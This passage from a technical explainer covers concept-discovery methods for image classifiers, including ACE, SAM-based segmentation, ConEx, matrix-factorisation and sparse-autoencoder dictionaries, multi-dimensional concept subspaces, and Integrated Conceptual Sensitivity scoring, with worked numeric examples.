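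*Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) tested ACE in industrial quality control, where the size of a hole or an edge may determine whether it is a defect. One network distinguished cracked from intact concrete with 99.9% accuracy. Cracks were the only significant feature in the photographs, so they should have been the dominant concept. But across three ACE runs, 80% of the concepts showed normal concrete. Most of those containing cracks scored close to 0, and no concept scored above 0.61.

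Posada-Moreno and colleagues' own method, SPACE, cuts images into squares and repeats each square until it fills the input, which avoids resizing. It also discards squares that a heatmap marks as unimportant. In each of two runs, it found a single concept, cracks, with a score of 1. They blame ACE's low scores on its segmentation, padding and resizing. A segment boundary tends to run along the edge of a crack, which separates the crack from the surface around it.

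Another criticism of ACE concerns the images it uses for contrast. To train a CAV, ACE compares enlarged segments with whole random photographs. The classifier can separate the two sets by the grey filling or the blur from enlargement, so the CAV may point towards "processed segment" as much as towards "crack". SPACE avoids this by making its contrast images from random squares, tiled in the same way as its concept images.

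TCAV may have exaggerated the failure. The experiment used the last dense layer, where, as the previous section explained, a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. A crack concept that scores 0 there may have a CAV that points only slightly away from the class "cracked". The result shows that the combination of steps can fail badly, but not how much each step contributed. *FACE* (2025) has the same limitation. It compared methods on a ResNet-34 classifier with 10,000 ImageNet images, and ACE did substantially worse at adding and removing concepts than methods that find concepts directly in the activations.

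### Concepts that are not regions

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that ACE can only find concepts that are groups of pixels. A photograph's blur, the symmetry of a face, the number of wheels and the position of one part above another don't belong to any single segment. A segment cut from around a wheel, for example, keeps the wheel's texture but not its position relative to the other wheels.

Attribution over segments can then mislead. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle only when two wheels stand side by side below a frame. Removing either wheel lowers the output, so both wheels get credit, but the scores would look the same if the network simply counted wheel texture. The pasted images can help distinguish these cases. If the network fails to recognise a class when its concepts are scattered over a blank background, their arrangement may matter, although a missing concept would have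 the same effect.

Segments also share a weakness with the woodpecker heatmap, because a cluster of red patches doesn't show whether the patches were grouped by colour, texture or outline. Someone has to look at the examples and name the cluster, and a name such as "red stripe" may be more specific than the examples justify.

### Which network decides what is similar

The original ACE experiments used Inception-V3 both as the classifier under study and to measure similarity between segments. Ghorbani and colleagues justify using its activations by citing earlier research, which found that distances in the final layers of such networks match human judgements of similarity well. Clustering the activations therefore replaces sorting the segments by hand. Each cluster also shows which segments the classifier represents similarly.

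Clusters can hide distinctions that the classifier makes if the activations come from a different network. Suppose an analyst wants to explain a classifier of skin photographs but clusters the segments with Inception-V3, which was trained on everyday images. Inception-V3 might put two pigment patterns in the same cluster even though the skin classifier treats one as evidence of disease and the other as evidence against it. If the patterns are equally common and one contributes 2 to the logit while the other contributes −2, the cluster's average contribution is 0, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that pigment doesn't matter.

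The score can still be correct, whichever network formed the cluster. Removing every segment in the cluster and measuring the change in the skin classifier's output shows how much those regions mattered as a group, but it does not show that the classifier represents them as one concept.

Using a separate network can make two classifiers easier to compare, because both are scored on the same concepts. If the network's outputs resemble people's judgements, it may also produce groups that are easier to name. Using the classifier's own activations still requires choosing a layer, and the grouping depends on that choice. Earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, and later ones at matching objects. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and chose mixed_8 as the best compromise, while Huang and colleagues used mixed4c in GoogLeNet.

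### Better boundaries with the Segment Anything Model

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) replaces colour-based superpixels with learned boundaries. Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, trained it to take a prompt, such as a point in an image, and return a mask, the set of pixels that make up the object there. A point on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so SAM can return three masks for one point, typically a whole object, a part and a smaller part. To segment a whole image, it takes a grid of 32 by 32 points as prompts, keeps the stable masks with high confidence scores, and removes near-duplicates. This produced about 100 masks per image in a dataset of 11 million photographs.

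Results from a different task suggest how much segment boundaries matter. *SPiXSeg* (2026) describes a system that outlines an object by selecting from ready-made regions. Replacing regions from SAM 3.1 with superpixels from the EPOC algorithm lowered the best score that any selection could reach by about 9 points. This shows that poor segmentation limits the steps that follow, though the figure doesn't transfer directly to ACE, which uses SLIC rather than EPOC.

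SAM's masks can overlap. For example, the mask of a person includes the shirt they are wearing. This does little harm when TCAV scores each concept separately, but a Shapley value requires the output for every combination of present and absent concepts, and "shirt present, person absent" has no obvious meaning if the person's mask contains the shirt. Counting both masks also credits the shirt's pixels twice unless the method assigns them to only one mask. A simple remedy is to keep only the finest masks that cover at least 1% of the image, as *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) does. ACE's segments also overlap across its three resolutions, but not within any one of them.

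SAM returns masks without names, so the method still has to group masks that show the same concept and choose which network's activations to use for measuring their similarity. The masks also reflect what people regard as objects, because annotators labelled the early training images. They may therefore not match the regions a classifier relies on, such as a patch of background or half of an object.

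SAM works less well on some kinds of images. *SAM-CP* (2024) shows a motorcycle that SAM broke into many messy pieces and a pair of skis that it treated as two objects. *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (2024) found that SAM and related models struggle with tree-like shapes and with objects whose texture resembles their surroundings. The main error with tree-like shapes was cutting them into too many pieces. Such objects were probably rare in SAM's training data, since other segmentation models did not fail on them in the same way. *Boosting Segment Anything Model to Generalize Visually Non-Salient Scenarios* (2026) adds other difficult cases, including camouflaged animals, dark scenes and polyps (growths that look much like the tissue around them).

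Medical images are a particular concern because doctors and regulators may want explanations for them. SAM relies on distinct objects and sharp edges, so it is less dependable where boundaries are diffuse, according to *BruNet* (2026), a paper on bruises. *SAM 3* (2025) introduced a version that segments whatever matches a given noun phrase, which could supply names along with masks. But *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything* (2026) reports that this version returned no masks for "iris" or "sclera" in images of eyes. *MedSAM3* (2025) found that SAM 3 performed inconsistently on medical images and failed almost completely on some datasets.

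Further training can help. In *Medical SAM3* (2026), a version adapted to medical images reached overlap scores of 87.9% and 86.1% on two sets of polyp images where the original had failed badly. A polyp that the segmenter misses cannot become a concept, so the explanation will leave it out even if the classifier relied on it. An analyst should therefore check the masks before trusting scores based on them.

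### ConEx: starting from names

ACE finds groups first and leaves people to name them, whereas ConEx starts with the names. Elisha and colleagues ask GPT-4o, a language model, for visual attributes of each class. For the golden retriever, these included "floppy ears" and "black nose", but also "friendly expression" and "athletic build", which are harder to locate. A tool called GroundedSAM then searches the class's images, using one component to locate what each phrase describes and another, SAM, to draw the mask.

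Two filters remove unreliable concepts. GroundedSAM must find the concept in at least 15% of the class's images, and its masks must overlap the object's mask by at least 20% on average. The filters left 348 concepts for a dataset of bird species, 189 for dog breeds and 3,602 for ImageNet. Raising both thresholds to 40% or lowering them to 5% and 10% made the heatmaps less faithful to the classifier.

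ConEx computes a CAV for each concept by averaging the activations of 100 segments that show it and subtracting the average for 100 segments of other concepts. Both sets consist of segments, whereas ACE compares segments with whole photographs. In convolutional networks, ConEx passes the image and its mask through the layers together, and each layer keeps only activations that come from the segment. This avoids enlarging the segment and filling the area around it with grey. For vision transformers, ConEx processes the whole image and averages the activations of the patches in the segment, so some information from the surroundings can leak in.

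The method then scores each concept by removal. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives the class for the whole image, and $p_{-k}$ the probability after ConEx sets the regions where it detects concept $k$ to zero. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$w_k = 1 - \frac{p_{-k}}{p},$$

the fraction of the probability that disappears with the concept. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a score of 1/3. This is an attribution score, with blanked-out regions as the baseline. ConEx uses it to weight the concepts' individual heatmaps and combine them into one. Because it removes one concept at a time, the scores need not add up to the prediction. If either the ears or the nose would be enough to identify a dog, removing one changes nothing, and both score 0.

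Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with ACE on ImageNet. For a ResNet50 classifier, ConEx scored 51.2 and ACE 44.9 when they added concepts in order of importance, where higher is better. When they removed concepts, ConEx scored 8.7 and ACE 10.8, where lower is better. In the matching task with 58 people, participants chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx's concepts and 58% of the time with ACE's.

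The comparison changes both the way of finding concepts and the way of scoring them, since ACE ranks its concepts with TCAV. A further experiment built the CAVs in ACE's way but left the rest of ConEx unchanged. On a different test, which adds pixels in the order given by the heatmap, this change lowered the score from 59.2 to 57.5. That is still well above several ordinary heatmap methods, so the way ConEx builds its CAVs may account for only a small part of its advantage.

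Starting from names also limits which concepts ConEx can find. GPT-4o proposes what people associate with a class, and the second filter favours concepts that lie on the object. Elisha and colleagues suggest that such concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations. This could be a serious drawback in an audit, which often aims to find out whether the classifier relies on a spurious correlation. A basketball jersey barely overlaps the mask of a ball, so ConEx could easily discard the jersey concept, which ACE ranked first.

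## Finding concepts inside a layer's activations

Segmentation limits a method to concepts that fill a region of the image. The alternative is to search for recurring patterns in the activations. The network processes whole images or simple crops, and an algorithm expresses the resulting activations in terms of a few shared directions.

### Rewriting activations as concept values

Kůr and colleagues describe such a method as a pair of functions. An encoder $E$ turns an image's activations $z$ into a short list of concept values $u_1, \dots, u_k$, and a decoder $D$ turns these values back into activations. The decoder usually relies on a dictionary, a list of directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ with one for each concept. It rebuilds the activations as

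$$\hat z = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_k v_k .$$

If the value for stripes is 2 and the value for grass is 1, the rebuilt activations are twice the stripes direction plus the grass direction.

The reconstruction $\hat z$ rarely matches $z$ exactly, because a few dozen concepts have to represent hundreds or thousands of activations. The prediction head therefore gives different outputs for $\hat z$ and $z$, and the difference is the fidelity error. Scores computed from the concept values explain the output for $\hat z$, so when the fidelity error is large, they explain the original prediction poorly. A CAV acts as an encoder for one concept, but TCAV has no decoder, so it cannot measure what its concepts leave out.

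Fitting a dictionary means stacking the activations of many images as the rows of a matrix $A$, then finding a matrix $U$ of concept values and a matrix $V$ whose columns are the directions, so that $A \approx UV^\top$. Fel and colleagues showed that several discovery methods, including the clustering in ACE, minimise the same error, $\|A - UV^\top\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and those of $UV^\top$. The methods differ in their constraints. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) adds sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to this group of methods.

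| Method | Concept values | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | One value is 1, the rest are 0 | Any |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Any, positive or negative | At right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Never negative | No negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | Computed by a small network, few non-zero, never negative | Any |

Written out, NMF solves

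$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UV^\top\|_F^2 .$$

Non-negative matrix factorization requires activations that are never negative. Many networks meet this requirement because their layers replace negative numbers with zero. The method approximates the activations as a sum of concepts with no negative terms, so concepts can't cancel each other.

### A matrix factorised by hand

Suppose a layer has three channels and the network processes three photographs: a striped cloth, a lawn, and a zebra on grass. Their activations are the rows of

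$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 4 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row is twice the first plus the second, so two directions are enough: $(2,1,0)$ for stripes and $(0,1,3)$ for grass. The zebra photograph scores 2 for stripes and 1 for grass. Apart from rescaling or reordering the directions, this is the only exact NMF solution with two concepts. A direction with a negative share of stripes or grass would have a negative entry in the first or third channel, which NMF does not allow, and two directions that both mix stripes with grass could not rebuild both of the pure photographs. Real channels seldom separate concepts this cleanly, and when they don't, NMF can have many solutions that fit about equally well.

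With two clusters, k-means produces a much worse result. It puts the cloth and the lawn in one cluster and the zebra alone in the other, because the cloth and lawn activations are closest (a squared distance of 13, versus 17 and 20 for the other pairs). K-means assigns each photograph to only one cluster, so it cannot represent the zebra photograph as stripes plus grass.

PCA fits the matrix exactly but requires directions at right angles. If one is $(2,1,0)$, the other must be a multiple of $(-0.4, 0.8, 3)$, and any other pair at right angles would also include a direction with both positive and negative entries. Such a direction adds to some channels and subtracts from others, which makes it hard to illustrate with photographs. PCA also picks out variation, so it may miss a concept that every image shares. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA may miss for a dog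 class if it appears in every picture.

They compared the three methods on the last layer of three classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes. For ResNet50, PCA had the lowest relative reconstruction error at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and k-means at 0.66. But PCA was the least stable. When they refitted each dictionary on different subsets of the images and matched up the directions, the mismatch was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means. NMF was therefore much more stable than PCA, with only slightly higher reconstruction error.

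### Positions, crops and earlier layers

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which applies NMF to the last grid of activations in a convolutional network. In ResNet50 this grid has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels each. ICE treats every position in every image of a class as a separate row of $A$, so 1,000 photographs give 49,000 rows. For a new image, it keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the concept values that best rebuild each position. The values for one concept form a small map, which ICE enlarges to highlight where the concept appears. ICE also records the part of the activations that the dictionary does not rebuild, whereas ACE discards unused segments.

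Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the concepts. They split 157 online participants into nine groups, one for each combination of three methods (NMF, k-means and PCA) and three classifiers. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five from the same class, so random guesses would be right 20% of the time. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, participants were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA. In the same order, the figures were 81%, 79% and 57% for a classifier of bird species, and 63%, 45% and 40% for Inception-V3.

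NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but better than k-means only for Inception-V3. The k-means groups saw clusters of grid positions, so the study did not test ACE's segments. It also used only the five most heavily weighted of ten concepts, and images in which the chosen concept was strongly active. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first setting, confidence averaged 78% with both NMF and PCA, though the PCA group was right about half as often as the NMF group.

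*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues) applies NMF to random rectangular crops instead of grid positions, enlarging each crop to the input size and averaging its activations over the grid. This avoids the grey filling around ACE's segments, and many classifiers are trained on crops, but enlarging a crop changes the apparent size of what it shows. CRAFT collects the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true label, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labelling. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the mistake to two concepts from the shovel class, "dirt" and "ski pants" (people often wear ski pants to clear snow).

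One reason given for using crops is that ICE's concepts depend on location, so grass at the top of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the bottom. This seems overstated, because ICE uses one dictionary for all positions. Both patches can share the same direction, and only their concept values are recorded separately.

CRAFT uses recursion to split concepts that become blended in the last layer. To separate the classes there, the network has to bring images of the same class close together, which also blends distinct concepts. A direction found in that layer may therefore correspond to a confusing mixture of crops. CRAFT takes the images that contain the confusing concept, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and applies NMF again to split the concept into sub-concepts. The analyst can repeat this at still earlier layers. In experiments with human participants,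 the sub-concepts were more coherent than the concepts they came from. However, someone still has to notice that a concept needs splitting, and they may miss a mixture that looks uniform.

### Tying the dictionary to the predictions

NMF penalizes errors of the same size equally in every channel, but the prediction head weights channels differently. Suppose the decoder rebuilds the activations $(4,3,3)$ as $(4,3,2.9)$. If the head gives the third channel a weight of 50, the logit falls by 5. An error ten times as large in a channel with zero weight would not change the logit. *FACE* (2025) demonstrated the problem with images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. Replacing the original activations with CRAFT's reconstructions reduced accuracy for the class "train" to 40%.

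FACE adds a penalty for changing the predictions:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; V \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UV^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(A)\,\|\,p(UV^\top)\big).$$

Here $p(A)$ and $p(UV^\top)$ are the class probabilities that the head computes from the original and the rebuilt activations. The KL divergence measures how far the second set departs from the first, and is zero when they are identical. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this divergence in the total. FACE alternates between updating $U$ and $V$, taking small steps that reduce the total and setting any negative entry to zero.

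For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, FACE lowered the average divergence from CRAFT's 0.24 to 0.22 but raised the reconstruction error from 0.451 to 0.497. On photographs of faces, the divergence fell further, from 0.11 to 0.02. The paper also derives a guarantee that the differences in class probability, added up over all classes, cannot exceed $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At a divergence of 0.22, this limit is 0.66 out of a possible 2, so the guarantee is loose on ImageNet.

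The penalty can also be too strong. A small $\lambda$ of $10^{-5}$ made the concepts more faithful in tests that added or removed them, but the benefit fell sharply on ImageNet and another large dataset once $\lambda$ exceeded about $10^3$. On the face dataset, which has only four classes, results kept improving up to about $10^5$. An analyst therefore has to tune the penalty for each dataset.

The penalty depends only on the product $UV^\top$. When channels are less clean than in the zebra example, several non-negative dictionaries may rebuild exactly the same activations and therefore give the same predictions, so the penalty cannot favour one over another. It influences which information the dictionary keeps, but not how the dictionary divides that information into concepts. For the class "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair while FACE's showed facial features, and the paper concludes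 that the network relies on the face. Matching predictions alone would not establish this. The paper did not test whether people find FACE's concepts recognisable, and the published method works only with convolutional networks.

### Why a concept may need more than one direction

All these methods represent a concept as a single direction. If a wheel seen from the side activates different channels from a wheel seen at an angle, the dictionary needs either a separate direction for each view or one direction that fits neither view well. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) instead represents a concept as a subspace, which contains every linear combination of several directions. Two directions span a plane, and MCD's concepts typically have dozens of dimensions.

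MCD represents the activation vector at each grid position as a combination of as few other activation vectors as possible. The vectors in each combination tend to come from the same subspace as the vector they represent, so a clustering algorithm can use the combinations to group vectors by subspace. MCD then applies PCA within each group and keeps as many directions as appear necessary to represent it.

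The subspaces rarely cover the whole activation space. MCD therefore adds a leftover component, which contains everything at right angles to all of them. It can split any activations $z$ exactly into

$$z = z^{(1)} + z^{(2)} + \dots + z^{(k)} + z^{\perp},$$

where $z^{(i)}$ lies in the subspace of concept $i$ and $z^\perp$ is the leftover. The length of $z^{(i)}$ indicates how strongly the concept is present. When the head is a weighted sum, the contributions of the parts add up to the logit, apart from the head's constant. In a photograph of a police van, the concepts roughly corresponded to windows, markings, blue lights, a building and tyres. The leftover mainly covered the background and was the only part that lowered the logit.

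This sum would be exact even for badly chosen concepts, because the leftover absorbs whatever they miss. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the head the concepts cover. If $w$ is the list of weights for a class and $w^\perp$ is the part of it in the leftover space, the score is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\|w^\perp\|^2}{\|w\|^2}.$$

With weights $(3,4)$ and a single concept along the first axis, $\eta = 1 - 16/25 = 0.36$. Yet for an image with activations $(5,0)$, that concept accounts for the entire logit of 15. The score therefore describes the classifier's weights, not the concept's share of any particular prediction.

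MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach $\eta = 0.5$ on ten ImageNet classes, whereas a dictionary of single orthogonal directions needed 146.7. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that subspaces give much more concise explanations. But each subspace had about 44 dimensions, so the MCD concepts used more than 200 dimensions in total. A person has fewer concepts to read, but the description of the activations is no shorter. The comparison also used ICE with PCA instead of the NMF version that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

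A single concept covering the whole space would score perfectly but explain nothing. A version of MCD that used k-means needed only 2.7 concepts, but they were broad and hard to tell apart. Another version, which forced the subspaces to be at right angles, could not separate a golden retriever's head from its fur, although the unconstrained version could. The representations of head and fur may well overlap, since ordinary training doesn't force them to be at right angles.

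Using subspaces also makes a concept's effect harder to describe. Within the wheel subspace, one view of a wheel may raise the logit while another lowers it. There is no single direction along which to take a TCAV derivative, and "more wheel" has no fixed meaning. An attribution score avoids this problem by using the image's own $z^{(i)}$. But the wheel concept can still make contributions with opposite signs in two images where it is equally strong.

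### Segments and subspaces combined

MCD draws its concepts on the image as coarse, blocky maps because the grid has few positions. Grobrügge and colleagues suspected that people would struggle to understand these maps, so they developed HU-MCD (human-understandable MCD), presented at CVPR in 2025. It uses segments from SAM as candidate concepts, clusters their activations in the classifier under study, and builds an MCD subspace for each cluster. The number of clusters equals the average number of segments per image.

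HU-MCD computes a segment's activations by passing the mask through the network along with the image, as ConEx does. A convolution combines neighbouring pixels, so discarding everything that touches the segment's edge would shrink a small segment at every layer. Filling the edge with the average of nearby visible pixels prevents this, but a tightly outlined tyre could lose its shape. HU-MCD therefore applies the mask only after the first convolution. In ResNet50, this reveals a narrow band around the segment. HU-MCD also shrinks masks that cover more than a quarter of the image, because a large background mask could otherwise reveal the outline of the object it is meant to exclude.

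Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in an online survey of 41 people. Each participant saw 15 examples from a pool of 300, covering all three methods on five randomly chosen classes. Each example showed a test image with one region highlighted and five groups of images showing concepts from the same class. Participants chose the group that matched the region, but could select up to three groups or none if they were unsure. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

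| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61% | 38% | 38% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD was significantly better on every measure the researchers tested, which excludes the third row. MCD's results show why a single measure can mislead. People said they recognised half of its concepts but matched fewer than a third correctly. Their descriptions of different MCD concepts were nearly as similar as their descriptions of the same one, which explains the gap. An analyst learns little more from five recognisable concepts that all mean "dog" than from a heatmap.

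The survey doesn't show which change produced the gain. HU-MCD both finds concepts from segments and displays them as segments with sharp outlines, while MCD's maps have blocky edges, so some of the gain could come from the display alone. The ten classes, all familiar animals and vehicles, also suit SAM. Still, HU-MCD did find concepts outside the main object. For the class "tailed frog", one was human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. An auditor would want to know how much such a concept contributes, and the MCD subspaces make it possible to measure this as long as only linear operations follow the layer.

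### Choices that change the concepts

The number of concepts is the most visible choice. Zhang and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 5 to 50 concepts and found that larger ones followed the network's predictions more closely. In the *FACE* experiments, results on ImageNet improved sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off. FACE and CRAFT both use 25 as a practical compromise, not as an estimate of how many concepts the network has. NMF recomputes every direction when the number changes, while PCA keeps its existing directions and adds another. An NMF concept called "stripes" in a list of ten may split in two or disappear in a list of 25, so its scores in the two lists can't be compared directly.

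A fixed number of concepts may suit one network and not another. Vielhaben and colleagues compared two ResNet50 models that were trained differently. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts covered 0.89 of one model's weights by the $\eta$ score, but only 0.49 of the other's. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts gave the second model a lower score than three gave the first. Choosing a target for $\eta$ and letting the number of concepts vary is therefore more consistent across models, though the target is still arbitrary.

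Choosing a layer involves a tradeoff between scoring concepts easily and finding distinct ones. ICE, FACE and MCD usually work just before the final weighted sum, where a concept's contribution is easy to compute exactly. If CRAFT's argument is right, concepts are also most blended there. An earlier layer may separate them but makes scoring harder. Fel and colleagues noted that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all used deep layers without theoretical or quantitative support for the choice.

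A dictionary can also serve one class or all of them. ICE and FACE fit a separate dictionary for each class, which gives detailed concepts but no common vocabulary. The stripes directions for zebras and tigers are computed separately, so they may not represent the same concept. MCD allows either. PCA may benefit from a shared dictionary, because the presence of a dog's head varies once the data also include cars and boats. But a shared dictionary has to cover far more concepts, and methods designed for a single class don't easily scale to that many.

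### Sparse autoencoders and stability across training runs

A sparse autoencoder is designed for this larger task. Its encoder is a small neural network, usually a single layer, that computes all the concept values at once. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together on small batches of data, so the full matrix $A$ never has to fit in memory. The dictionary often has more concepts than the layer has dimensions, but only a few are active for any one input. In a common version called TopK, the encoder keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

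Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs on five vision models using all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. One model was DINOv2, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and computes activations for each. With 2,000 concepts and 90% of the values at zero, a TopK SAE accounted for 89.5% of the variance in DINOv2's activations. Two variants of NMF that can handle negative activations accounted for 67.4% and 55.5%.

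But the SAE's concepts changed from run to run. The researchers trained it four times on the same data with different random seeds, matched the directions in each pair of dictionaries as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the matches. The average was 0.54 for the TopK SAE and about 0.93 for the NMF relatives. They interpret a value near 0.5 as roughly half the concepts returning and half being new, although the same average could arise if every concept shifted moderately. In one comparison, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in the other run. Even an accurate attribution score for such a concept may be impossible to reproduce with a dictionary from another run.

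To make the learned directions more stable, the archetypal SAE requires each one to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. This keeps the directions within the convex hull of the data, the region the activations occupy. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the method first reduces them to 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each direction move slightly outside the hull. On DINOv2, RA-SAE reached a stability of 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variance, almost the same share as the TopK SAE.

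Some of this stability may come from a shared starting point. The published pseudocode starts each direction at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary. A stable dictionary can also be wrong, as in the zebra example, where k-means would produce the same wrong clustering every time.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues therefore also ran a test with known answers. They made twelve sets of artificial images, each image a collage of four objects such as gems, and checked whether every type of object had a concept that was active exactly when the object was present. For DINOv2, average accuracy was 94% with RA-SAE and 81% with the TopK SAE. Each dictionary had exactly as many concepts as there were types of object, but that number is unknown for natural photographs.

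On natural photographs, RA-SAE found concepts that would be hard to obtain by cutting images into segments. In a dictionary of 16,000 concepts for DINOv2, one responded to the shadows of dogs and another to the edges of flower petals. A third responded to barbers but not to their clients, a distinction that depends on the surrounding scene.

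## Scoring a concept direction by its contribution

TCAV scores a concept's direction by the slope of the output at an image's activations. Measuring a contribution instead requires choosing a baseline and tracking how the output changes between it and the image. Schrouff and colleagues' Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) does this by applying integrated gradients to a CAV.

### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

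Integrated gradients normally gives each activation its own score. An activation is one coordinate of a point in the layer's activation space, and we can rotate the coordinate system so that one axis points along the CAV. The integrated-gradients score for that axis is the concept's ICS.

Let $z$ be the image's activations, $z'$ the baseline's, and $p_k(z)$ the probability that the head gives class $k$. On the straight line from $z'$ to $z$, the activations move a distance $(z - z') \cdot v_C$ in the concept's direction. ICS multiplies this distance by the average slope of the probability in that direction:

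$$\mathrm{ICS}_{C,k}(z) = \big[(z - z')\cdot v_C\big]\int_0^1 \nabla p_k\big(z' + t(z - z')\big)\cdot v_C\,dt .$$

Averaging the slope deals with saturation, and multiplying by the distance makes the score depend on the image's content. If an image lies no further along the stripes direction than the baseline, stripes score zero, however steep the slope. For a class-wide score, Schrouff and colleagues average ICS over many images, which keeps the magnitudes that TCAV discards by counting only signs.

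The scores for several concepts need not add up to the change in the output. Suppose the head adds two activations, the image has $z = (1,1)$ and the baseline is zero, so the output rises by 2. A CAV of $(1,0)$ has a distance of 1 and a slope of 1, so it scores 1. A CAV of $(0.6,0.8)$ has a distance of 1.4 and a slope of 1.4, so it scores 1.96. The total is 2.96 because the two directions overlap and both scores count the shared part. If we replace the first CAV with $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to the second, it scores 0.04 and the total is 2.

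Attribution completeness therefore requires perpendicular directions that together span the whole layer. CAVs for stripes, horses and grass meet neither condition. If other directions contribute with the opposite sign, a single concept's contribution can exceed the total change in the output, giving an ICS score above 1, although Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw such scores.

### Two baselines with exact formulas

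The integral has a simple solution for some baselines. In the last layer of a two-class network, the probability is $p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. One such baseline is the nearest point where $p = 0.5$, which Schrouff and colleagues call the entropy-maximising baseline.

The shortest path from the undecided points to $z$ runs parallel to the weights $w$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $w$ and the CAV. The distance along the CAV is $\cos\theta$ times the distance along $w$, and the slope along the CAV is $\cos\theta$ times the slope along $w$. The distance along $w$ times the average slope along $w$ is the full rise in probability, $p - 0.5$. Multiplying the two cosines gives

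$$\mathrm{ICS}_C = \cos^2\theta\,(p - 0.5).$$

If the CAV is at 60 degrees to the weights, the squared cosine is 0.25. For a predicted probability of 0.9, the score is $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$, so the concept gets credit for 10 of the 40 percentage points above an even 50%.

A weakness of this baseline is that the image affects the score only through $p$. If stripes score four times as much as grass for one image, they do so for every image, including a lawn with no stripes. Squaring the cosine also removes its sign, so a CAV that points against the class gets the same 0.1. This makes sense as attribution, because the path to a confident prediction reduces that concept, and reducing it raises the probability. But the score doesn't mean that the concept is present and supports the class.

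Another option is the concept-forgetting baseline, which subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ of the concept from the image's own activations: $z' = z - \lambda v_C$. The path now runs along the CAV only. The distance is $\lambda$, and multiplying it by the average slope gives the entire change in probability:

$$\mathrm{ICS}_{C,k} = p_k(z) - p_k(z - \lambda v_C).$$

This method is plain removal, so if subtracting the concept lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3. Computing it takes two runs of the prediction head and no integral, but the score tends to double count when concepts interact.

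The choice of $\lambda$ is arbitrary. Schrouff and colleagues note that a small value makes every score small, while a large one can change predictions so much that every direction looks relevant. A fixed $\lambda$ also removes the same amount of the "stripes" direction from an image of a lawn as from an image of a zebra. In the last layer of a two-class network, any two images with the same predicted probability then get the same score for stripes, even if only one of them has stripes.

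The concept-occluding baseline subtracts just enough of the concept direction to reach the boundary of the CAV's own classifier, where the classifier's output doesn't favor either the presence or absence of the concept. With a fixed baseline, such as a black or white image, the distance to the baseline also depends on the image's content.

Subtracting a direction from the activations may still differ from removing the concept from the picture. Moving the activations twice as far as the concept-occluding baseline reflects them across the CAV classifier's boundary. Schrouff and colleagues found that an input could produce these reflected activations, and so reverse the classifier's output, while looking identical to the original and leaving the network's prediction unchanged.

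### Comparisons with TCAV where the answer is known

On the coloured bars, ICS with a black baseline, unlike TCAV, gave colour a score close to 0 for the network that reports orientation. Orientation scored about 0.5 for vertical bars and about −0.5 for horizontal ones.

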